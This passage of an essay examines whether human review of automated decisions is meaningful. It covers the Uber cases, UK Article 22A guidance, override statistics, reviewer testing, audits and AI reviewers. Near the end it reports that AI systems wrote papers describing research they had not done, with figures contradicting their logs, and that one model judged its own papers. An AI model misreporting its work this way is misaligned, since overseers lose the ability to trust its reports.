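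The three drivers won largely because the appeal court expected Uber to show what its staff had done, and Uber couldn't. The drivers themselves couldn't know what Uber's reviewers in Kraków had done. Fountain Court, a set of barristers' chambers, notes that the appeal judges overturned the lower court on this point, so Dutch judges had disagreed about whether the same reviewers' work counted as real review.

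The largest penalty so far was for decisions in which the regulator found no human reviewer. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 over incidents between 2018 and 2022, after complaints from 171 French drivers. It found that Uber had automatically suspended drivers it suspected of fraud, and had suspended or permanently removed drivers with low customer ratings. *Automated decisions* (2026), a statement from the French regulator CNIL, refers to a "complete absence of human intervention".

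Uber denies part of this. In *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, Sterling quotes a spokesperson who says Uber's policies include human reviews. Uber also says that it never automated permanent deactivations and that only 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021. It has appealed, and no court has made a final decision yet, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. If the appeal judges examine the permanent deactivations, they too will have to decide what counts as evidence that a person took part.

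### Britain's choice between review and safeguards

Britain kept the GDPR in its own law after leaving the EU, but on 5 February 2026 it replaced its version of Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D. Article 22A puts the regulators' answer to the loophole into law by defining a decision as solely automated "if there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision".

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, explained how it would apply the test in draft guidance published on 31 March 2026. According to the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), the reviewer should assess the decision while it can still be changed, have the authority to change it, and take into account the data and factors behind it. She should also be trained to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks. She has to assess the decision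 about each person. Occasional spot checks are not enough, because the unchecked decisions have no human involvement. Human involvement in designing the system is not enough either. The organisation should keep a record of the reviewer's involvement.

These criteria are much more specific than a ban on token gestures, but a reviewer could meet them and still miss errors. The call workers in Allegheny County caught bad scores because they could consult records that the tool had misread, not because they knew its logic. The ICO's criteria do not expressly require information independent of the system. In one of its examples, an automated clocking-in system flags an employee as repeatedly late, and a manager reviews the attendance data before issuing a warning. The ICO counts this as meaningful involvement. But if the clock was wrong, the manager might learn of it only by talking to the employee,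 and the example doesn't include a conversation.

The guidance is still a provisional statement of the law. The consultation closed on 29 May 2026, and in June the guidance's front page, the ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), still described it as a draft. Mondaq's *The UK ICO’s New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code* reports that the ICO had planned to issue the final version that summer. A statutory code of practice will follow and should take effect no earlier than 2027. Courts will have to take the code into account in relevant cases, which they don't have to do with ordinary guidance.

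A British bank now has two lawful ways to make a decision like the baker's. It can have an analyst genuinely review each application, which takes the decision outside the rules on automated decisions. Or it can let the system decide and provide four safeguards: tell the applicant about the decision, let him make representations, offer human intervention, and let him contest the result. The system may use sensitive data, such as health records, only if further conditions are met. Slaughter and May, a law firm, points out that a general privacy notice is not enough. The draft would have organisations tell people which aspects of their own case influenced the outcome.

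The baker could be better off with the second arrangement than with an analyst who only clicks. He would learn that his fall in takings had counted against him, and he could reply that the council had closed his street. But he would have to complain first, and someone would have to check whether the person who handled his complaint had really reconsidered the score or just signed it off again.

The choice also gives companies a reason to claim review falsely. A bank that calls its system "decision support" avoids the cost of the safeguards, and if its analysts just click to accept the system's output, it avoids most of the cost of review as well. The baker then gets neither the safeguards nor a real review. Whether the law prevents this depends on how often regulators check what the analysts actually do.

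### Red, amber and green

The ICO looked into whether human review was real in recruitment. Between March 2025 and January 2026, it spoke to more than 30 employers who had agreed to take part, according to Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog. Most used software that scored candidates on how well they fit a job, and hiring managers then chose whom to take forward.

Most employers told the ICO that they used candidates' scores to support managers' decisions. *Meaningful human involvement*, a chapter of the ICO's resulting report, concludes from the evidence that in practice these employers were making solely automated decisions. They could not consistently show how they stopped managers from relying on the scores when applications piled up. The ICO often saw signs that managers were unlikely to look at the scores or answers of lower-scoring candidates.

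The ICO illustrates the problem with a tool that rates each job candidate red, amber or green and lets the hiring manager read their answers. The manager is trained to review everyone, but she concentrates on the greens, reads some of the ambers and glances at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO regards the rejections of the red candidates as rubber-stamped and therefore solely automated, even though she clicked to reject each one and could have read their answers.

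A manager using a single hiring tool can make some decisions that count as human and others that count as automated, because she gives the people she hires a real review but rejects others on a red score alone. She may notice that a green candidate is weak, but she won't notice that a red one is strong, because she doesn't review the red candidates.

The employers took part voluntarily, and the chapter does not report how many of them fell short, so the findings don't show how common the practice is across Britain. But they show that employers' descriptions of their own systems are unreliable. The ICO relies on such descriptions in its draft impact assessment, *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), which cites a survey in which 84% of organisations using AI said they check its outputs and 67% said they check them significantly. The assessment also reports that only 1% of businesses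 handling digital personal data say they use automated decision-making, and suggests that the true figure is low because many systems keep some human involvement. If the recruitment findings hold more widely, some of that involvement would not count as real review.

### What override rates, times and reasons can prove

An obvious way to test a claim of review is to count how often reviewers disagree with the system. According to Data Protection Report (2019), another law firm's blog, the ICO wanted organisations in 2019 to flag reviewers who routinely agreed with an AI system and could not show that they had genuinely assessed its outputs. The ICO had good reason not to rely on routine agreement alone.

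From 2014 a computer system in Poland's employment offices sorted unemployed people into three profiles, which determined the kinds of help they could get. The clerk who interviewed them could change the profile. According to official figures publicised by the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital-rights group, clerks did so in 0.58% of cases. Critics said clerks rarely made changes because they lacked time, feared their supervisors and believed the computer was objective.

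They may well have been right, but we can't tell from the figure alone. Among 10,000 unemployed people, 0.58% is 58 changed profiles. If the system had assigned 58 people to the wrong profile and the clerks corrected them all, their review was perfect. If it had assigned 2,000 people wrongly, the clerks missed 1,942. A clerk might also have adjusted an answer during the interview to get the profile she thought suitable, which would not appear as an override. Someone would have had to check a sample of profiles independently to determine which explanation was right.

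The Constitutional Tribunal ruled against the system in 2018 because the government had set out in a regulation, rather than a statute, what data the system used. The scheme ended the following year, and Polish courts never had to decide whether the clerks' review was real.

A high override rate is just as hard to interpret. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) analyses oversight with signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out a signal from noise. The theory separates a reviewer's *sensitivity*, or how well she distinguishes wrong outputs from right ones, from her *response bias*, or how ready she is to object to anything. An override rate reflects both. If a system gets 500 of 10,000 cases wrong and two reviewers each override 495, their override rates are the same even if one catches far more of the errors.

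| | Reviewer who reads the files | Reviewer who overrides at random |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs corrected | 400 of 500 | About 25 of 500 |
| Right outputs spoiled | 95 of 9,500 | About 470 of 9,500 |
| Override rate | 4.95% | 4.95% |
| Errors after review | 195 | About 945 |

The usual measure of sensitivity is d′ = z(h) − z(f), where h is the share of wrong outputs a reviewer catches, f is the share of right outputs the reviewer overrides, and z converts a share into a position on the normal curve. The first reviewer catches 80% of wrong outputs and overrides 1% of right ones, so d′ is 0.84 − (−2.33), or about 3.2. The second overrides right and wrong outputs at the same rate, so d′ is zero. A regulator who sees only the override rate cannot tell the two reviewers apart, and a bank that sets its analysts an override quota will encourage the second kind.

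The override rate is more useful when broken down by type of output. Suppose the hiring manager has 500 candidates: 50 green, 100 amber and 350 red. She turns down 20 of the greens and accepts none of the reds. Counting only those 20 as overrides, her overall rate is 4%, which looks respectable, but her rate for red candidates is zero. That doesn't prove she ignored them, since all 350 may have been unsuitable, but an auditor can use it to decide which files to open.

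Time per case is better at ruling out real review than at establishing it. If doctors spent 1.2 seconds on each of Cigna's refusals, as ProPublica reported, they could not have read a medical record. But an analyst who keeps the baker's file open for ten minutes may be on the phone instead of reading it. Averages are particularly misleading. If the manager spends five minutes on each green candidate, 30 seconds on each amber and two seconds on each red, she averages about 37 seconds per candidate, even though 70% of them get only two seconds. Organisations that want to use times as evidence should therefore report them separately for each kind of output, as with overrides.

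Written reasons are better evidence of review when they include something the system did not supply. An analyst could have copied "High risk owing to declining revenue" straight from her screen. "Takings fell only during the roadworks, but existing debt is too high anyway" would be hard to write without looking into the case. But many correct refusals involve no such fact, so a careful analyst may have nothing to add. She might also write her reason after clicking, or have a language model write it. And if the bank asks for reasons only when she overrides the system, it will have no evidence about the cases where she agreed with it, which are the ones in doubt.

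### Testing the reviewer

None of these records directly measures whether a reviewer notices mistakes. An organisation can test this by mixing files with known errors among the real ones and counting how many she catches, while stopping the planted decisions from taking effect. If it also tracks how often she overrides outputs known to be right, it can estimate both h and f, the two rates that determine whether her review reduces errors.

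A small test gives only a rough estimate of how many errors the analyst catches. If she catches 16 of 20 planted errors, her rate is 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 56% to 94%. If she catches 80 of 100, the interval narrows to between about 71% and 87%. The planted errors also have to resemble the ones the system really makes. It is easy to plant a misread income figure, because the right one is in the accounts, but hard to plant a refusal that looks sound but turns away someone who would have repaid, because nobody knows who those people are. Reviewers may also be more careful than usual if they suspect a test.

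Langer, Lazar and Baum compare this kind of testing with checklists in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* A checklist for the AI Act's Article 14 might cover whether the overseer has received adequate training, has been told about automation bias, and has a stop button. A bank could tick every box for an analyst who confirms each score without reading it. In an empirical test, overseers would monitor a system for a set period, and researchers would record whether the overseers detected bad outputs and overrode them correctly.

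Such tests need people with experience in psychology or user studies, and results from one workplace may not apply in another. It is also unclear how often an organisation should repeat them, for example after a software update or a change of staff. Langer, Lazar and Baum suggest combining the methods, with an empirical test if the checklist gives no clear result. That would save money, but it would miss an analyst who passes every item on the checklist without reading anything. Selecting people for testing at random, or by the stakes of the decision, would be more likely to identify such an analyst.

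They also warn that without concrete standards almost any arrangement could count as compliant, especially if auditors accept justifications that an organisation produces afterwards. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, find a similar problem in the duty to make overseers aware of automation bias, because a state of mind is hard to enforce. The duty also falls mainly on the provider, while much of the bias may come from the deployer's workplace. They propose that technical standards draw on current research into how people use AI, and that both companies be accountable. For the baker's analyst, the bank would then have to answer for how many files it gives her, and the software company for how the screen presents a red score.

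A test can show that the analyst catches four errors in five, but what matters under Article 22 and Article 22A is whether she took a meaningful part in this refusal. She may be excellent on most days and still have clicked through the baker's file at the end of a long one. A court would have to consider her test results together with whatever the file contains, such as which documents she opened and for how long, or a note that she rang the baker to ask why his takings fell. The bank can automatically record which documents she opened and for how long in every case, but it will have the note only if she made the call.

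## What can be added to review, and whether it works

The bank could require that phone call before every refusal. Like most proposed remedies, this would address only one kind of failure. It would bring in facts missing from the file, such as the roadworks, but wouldn't help an analyst who still has 40 files to finish. Some remedies change how the analyst works on a case, while others change what the institution does before and after she sees it. Researchers have tested some of the changes to the analyst's work, but many of the institutional changes are still only recommendations.

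### Changing how the reviewer works

An analyst who sees a red score first may read the accounts looking for reasons to agree with it. One remedy is to have her record her decision before she sees the score. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this and two similar designs, in which people had to wait for the AI's advice or ask for it. The 199 participants had to reduce the carbohydrates in a meal. They accepted wrong advice less often with these designs than with simple explanations, but they gave the worst ratings to the designs that worked best. But in the heart-sound experiment, judging first did not help physicians resist a failing system.

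Judging first also takes about as long as deciding without the system, so the bank would lose most of the time it hoped to save. But as *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* points out, the bank would gain a record of what the analyst thought before she saw the output. If she approved the baker's loan at first and refused it after seeing the score, an auditor could ask her why she changed her mind.

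Reviewers need enough time to check decisions properly, which is the argument for limiting their workload. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) studied computerised reminders to primary-care clinicians in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*. Each additional reminder during a patient's visit made clinicians about 30% less likely to accept one. However, the study found no evidence that overall workload affected acceptance, or that clinicians became less responsive to a new reminder over time. Removing unnecessary prompts may therefore help more than reducing overall workload, although the study measured whether clinicians accepted reminders, not whether they caught errors. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* also recommends enforced breaks, rotation between tasks and shared shifts, but doesn't test them.

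Training can correct some habits. In *Automation Bias and Errors* (Skitka, Mosier and colleagues, 2000), people monitored automated equipment in a simulated flight. Participants who had learned about automation bias followed fewer wrong directives, but they missed just as many problems that the equipment had failed to report. Similar training might teach the analyst to check a red score against the accounts without making her more likely to notice a problem in a file the system had marked green.

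Practice on known errors is meant to keep a reviewer looking for mistakes she rarely meets. The best evidence comes from people searching for targets in pictures. In *Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors in Visual Search Tasks*, Wolfe, Horowitz and colleagues (2007) found that people missed far more targets when only 1% or 2% of pictures contained one than when half did. Short practice sessions with many targets and full feedback largely solved the problem, even after targets became rare again.

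Rarity had made people less willing to report a target, not less able to recognise one. If planted errors work by making the analyst more willing to report errors, she will catch more wrong outputs but also override more correct ones. Suppose the share of errors she catches rises from 30% to 50%, and the share of correct outputs she overrides rises from 1% to 3%. Over 10,000 cases, if the system is wrong 10% of the time, the number of errors after review would fall from 790 to 770. If it is wrong 2% of the time, the number would rise from 238 to 394. The bank should therefore also plant correct outputs that look suspicious, and tell her when she has overridden one.

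*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* suggests that reviewers who miss a test case should get a break, a change of task or retraining. It also warns that such monitoring is workplace surveillance. Managers could use the results to rate staff, who might then learn to spot the test cases rather than the errors.

Finally, the bank could require a written reason whether or not she agrees with the score. Disagreeing would then take no more writing than agreeing, and she would have to answer for approvals too. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that people made fewer errors of both kinds when they had to answer for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. They did not test requiring a written reason for every case. Such reasons can easily become stock phrases, and at one minute per file, writing them would take an hour of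 a 60-file day.

### Adding a second reviewer

In the simulated flights, two-person crews missed as many problems as people working alone and were just as likely to follow wrong directives. Whether a second reviewer helps depends on how often both reviewers make the same mistakes and on what happens when they disagree.

The next table shows the errors left in 10,000 cases with two reviewers who each catch 30% of wrong outputs and wrongly override 1% of right ones, assuming their mistakes are unrelated.

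| | System wrong in 2% of cases | System wrong in 10% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| No reviewer | 200 | 1,000 |
| One reviewer | 238 | 790 |
| Two reviewers, and either can override | 293 | 669 |
| Two reviewers, and both must agree to override | 183 | 911 |

If either reviewer can override the system, the pair catches 51% of wrong outputs but also spoils almost twice as many right ones as a single reviewer would. That improves results with the poor system and worsens them with the good one. If both must agree to override, they catch only 9% of wrong outputs but spoil almost no right ones. If the two always make the same mistakes, either rule gives the same result as a single reviewer, for twice the work.

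The totals count every mistake equally. The EU's two-person check on biometric matches lets either person block a match, which makes sense if a wrongful arrest is much worse than a missed lead.

Reviewers may do better if they discuss a case than if they only vote on it. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, asked experienced researchers to score proposals for AI safety research. Four people scored each set of proposals alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Before discussion, the two pairs' preferences matched 53% of the time. Afterwards, they matched 68% of the time on judgments that the researchers called strongly confident. Some of the original disagreements arose because someone had misread a proposal, a mistake that a colleague can quickly correct.

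Part of that gain comes from leaving out the less confident judgments, and agreement does not prove that the researchers were right. A bank can't leave out difficult applicants, but it could send a case to a second analyst whenever the first is unsure. The second analyst should form an opinion before hearing the first analyst's, or the second may repeat the first's mistake.

### Evidence and approval before use

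These remedies take for granted that the institution should use the system at all. Green would make a government agency justify that before it starts. He proposes two stages:

1. The agency writes a report explaining why the algorithm suits the decision, and giving evidence that the people who will oversee it can do so.
2. The agency publishes the report, and may not use the algorithm until the public or an elected body has reviewed and approved it.

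Green would put the burden of proof on the agency by assuming that human oversight doesn't work until the agency shows that it does. When he wrote, no policy required anyone to test people and an algorithm together before the algorithm was used.

Green recommends testing the algorithm first with laypeople, whom researchers can recruit online quickly and cheaply, and then with the practitioners who would use it. He says the agency should adopt it only if the tests suggest that it will improve practitioners' decisions and that they can oversee it. Results from laypeople may not carry over to practitioners, because automation bias seems to appear more often among casual online workers than among experts in their own field. Green accepts that such tests may become less necessary as researchers learn more.

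A bank could run the test on old applications, comparing the score alone, analysts alone and analysts with the score. Vaccaro and colleagues' meta-analyses suggest that the combination would often do worse than the better of the other two, so the test would be useful before the bank hires reviewers. Reliably distinguishing an 8% error rate from a 10% one takes about 3,200 decisions in each group. At eight minutes per file, each group of analysts would need about 427 hours. The test would also reveal little about wrongful refusals unless it included files with known mistakes.

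Even a good test eventually goes out of date. Green cites evidence that judges' use of algorithms changes over time, and recommends that agencies keep tracking overrides after they adopt an algorithm, including any racial disparities in those overrides.

For the second stage, Green points to procedures that already exist. Under a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, a city department that wants surveillance technology must publish a report on its proposed uses and effects, and the City Council votes after a public meeting. Federal agencies that make regulations must publish a proposal, accept comments and justify the final rule in light of those comments. Green would extend such procedures to algorithms. If an approved system then caused harm, people could question the leaders who chose it as well as the employee who used it.

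Nobody has shown that the two stages together produce better decisions. Public approval can also go wrong. In Flint, pressure from residents ended the use of a tool that was good at finding defective pipes. Green calls public participation in these choices an open challenge. His proposal is also designed for governments. A bank's directors or its regulator could demand the evidence required in the first stage, but borrowers have no council to vote in the second.

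### Audits, appeals and suspension

Once a system is in use, someone has to find out what the reviewers miss. Gaube and colleagues give the example of an AI tool that looks for bleeding in head scans. Radiologists check its findings as they work, a senior radiologist audits their diagnoses, and safety officers watch for a gradual decline in the tool's accuracy. The audit can catch errors that a tired radiologist approved, but it usually comes too late to help the patient.

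An audit sample has to be random and include cases in which the reviewer agreed with the system. The auditor should decide each case without seeing the original result. Suppose the bank audits 200 files a month and normally finds errors in 2% of them, or about four. It could suspend the score whenever an audit finds nine or more. If the error rate stayed at 2%, about one audit in 50 would lead to a suspension by chance. If the rate tripled to 6%, about 85% of audits would lead to one.

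Setting the limit in advance matters because suspension is expensive and managers will be tempted to explain away bad results. Someone must have the authority to suspend the system without asking the people who depend on it, and the bank needs enough trained staff to decide applications by hand while it is suspended. The EDPS also wants systems to halt, or hand a case to a person, when conditions go beyond what their designers intended. It warns against assuming that this will happen by itself.

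Some audits cover AI developers rather than individual decisions. In July 2026 Illinois became the first American state to require annual independent audits of large developers of frontier AI, the most advanced general-purpose models. The audits start in 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster. They may improve the models on which other companies build, but an auditor could approve the company behind the bank's model without learning that the bank's analysts never open the accounts.

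Appeals can catch errors that an audit of the file cannot, because the applicant may know something that nobody recorded. The person hearing the appeal should be new to the case, have the power to change the result and gain nothing from upholding it. Being new to the case is not enough. Nick van Terheyden's first appeal against Cigna went to another Cigna doctor, who upheld the refusal, and only an outside reviewer reversed it.

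Appeals also depend on people using them. If a bank wrongly refuses 100 applicants and only five appeal, 95 wrongful refusals remain even if every appeal succeeds. The bank could learn more from those five appeals by looking for other applicants with the same problem, such as the other shops on the street with the roadworks.

### AI systems as reviewers

An AI reviewer doesn't get bored and could read every file in full, but it may not recognise a bad decision, particularly when there is no fixed answer. *TASTE* tested this kind of judgment with 92 pairs of research proposals. The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the proposal experts preferred in 60% of pairs, where guessing would score 50%. Baig and colleagues estimate that human researchers would score 77%. Sarah Wang reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* (2026) that three newer models with greater general ability did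 not show better judgment in a November rerun of the test. Two scored near chance and the third scored below it.

The results are rough, with a margin of about ten percentage points either way on each model's score. Fable 5 reached 69% on the 74 pairs that compared proposals written for different questions. A commenter on the online forum LessWrong objected that the researchers in *TASTE* had only about ten minutes per proposal, while the model did little reasoning and could not search the web. The test measures agreement with experts' preferences, and nobody knows which proposals would have led to better research.

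AI reviewers look more useful when they can compare a claim with a record. Inc. Russia, a business publication, reports that researchers at Carnegie Mellon University gave nine AI systems 15 open scientific problems and had GPT-6 Astra judge the 135 resulting papers. The judge failed 114 of them on research integrity, mostly because they described work that the systems had not done. Some gave figures that contradicted the systems' logs. Human scientists always agreed with the judge about the direction of the research, but only about two-thirds of the time about its scientific quality.

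GPT-6 Astra was one of the nine systems it judged, and it wrote 11 of the 21 papers that passed. Those 11 may well have deserved to pass, but GPT-6 Astra was a poor choice to judge its own papers.

Even a separate checker may share the system's mistakes. Suppose the bank's system misreads the income in 500 of 10,000 files, and a second AI system checks every figure. If the checker also misreads 5% of files, but its mistakes are unrelated to the first system's, it will misread about 25 of those 500 files and catch the other errors. If it is built on the same model and misreads 250 of the 500 in the same way, it will miss those 250 errors. The checker is 95% accurate overall in both cases, so the bank can't tell from its accuracy how many of the system's errors it will catch.

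Asking the same model several times has the same limitation. Repetition removes random errors, but if five copies all mistake monthly income for annual income, they will agree on the wrong figure. The bank would do better to use a different method, such as a simple program that adds up the baker's deposits, and to test any checker on errors the system has actually made. People who rely on the same faulty file can also make the same mistakes as the system.

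### A procedure for the credit analyst

The bank's analyst can review cases carefully only if she reviews fewer of them. Suppose 20 of her 60 daily files are refusals or borderline scores. If the system approves the other 40 by itself, she has 24 minutes per file instead of eight. The bank would then combine her reviews with other checks.

| Part of the procedure | What it would catch | What it could miss |
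|---|---|---|
| Test of analysts and score together before use | Reviewers who add more errors than they remove | Habits that develop later |
| Program that recalculates income from deposits | Monthly income recorded as annual income | Cash takings, or the reason for a fall |
| Analyst records a view of the accounts before seeing the score | A red score on a sound business | Facts missing from the accounts |
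| Call to the applicant before a refusal | The roadworks | A false or mistaken explanation |
| Second analyst when the first is unsure or disagrees with the score | Misreadings and hasty overrides | Mistakes that both make |
| Planted files and random monthly audits, including automatic approvals | Inattention, and a rise in visible errors | Sound-looking refusals of people who would have repaid |
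| Loans to a small random sample of refused applicants | Refusals of people who would have repaid | Rare kinds of business |
| Appeal to someone new, with authority to reverse | Errors that the applicant can point out | Applicants who never appeal |
| Named manager who must suspend the score at a set error rate | A fault that affects many applicants | A single unusual case |

For the baker, the call matters most. The analyst would see a fall in takings, ask him about it and learn that the council had closed his street. She could still refuse him because his debt was too large, but the reason would be her own, and he would have had a chance to answer it. If the system had also misread his income, the program would probably have flagged the figure before she opened the file.

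The sample loans are the hardest part to defend to the bank's directors, because the bank would expect to lose money on many of them. They may also hurt borrowers who can't repay, so the bank should keep the loans small and exclude applicants who plainly can't afford one. Without these loans, the bank would never find out how many good applicants it rejects because of their scores.

Nobody has tested this combination, and the parts could interfere with one another. An analyst might take less care if she knows that a colleague and an auditor may check her decision and that someone may appeal it. The bank would need to test the whole procedure and drop any part that finds no errors.

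### When institutions only go through the motions

Institutional review can also become a rubber stamp. A director can sign a test report as quickly as an analyst can click "confirm", and a department that wants a system can write an impact assessment that recommends it. In 2020 the British exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had an external advisory group, but the EDPS notes that the group had no power to change how Ofqual applied the algorithm. The Royal Statistical Society offered to help review the algorithm but faced non-disclosure agreements and limited engagement.

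A careless institutional review can do more harm than an inattentive analyst. The analyst may wrongly refuse one baker, but a board that approves a bad score without reading the evidence affects every applicant. Its approval also makes the score look safe, which is Green's complaint about requirements for human review. Neither an auditor's approval nor an analyst's is a useful check if they would have given it whether the system worked or not.

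But institutions have some advantages that she lacks. She decides about 15,000 files a year, while the board decides whether to keep the score only once or twice a year, so it can spend several days on the evidence. That evidence can also include counts that outsiders can repeat, such as how many planted errors the analysts caught. And outsiders can sometimes make an institution give a proper answer. American courts often check whether an agency responded to public comments on a new regulation, which makes it riskier for the agency to ignore them.

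The bank can also make permission to use the score expire every year unless the managers produce new test results and someone without a stake in the score accepts them. If the score instead stays in use until someone objects, a late or careless audit has no consequences for the managers. The person who accepts the results could still sign without reading them, so the bank should publish them and let its regulator rerun the test on a fresh sample of files.
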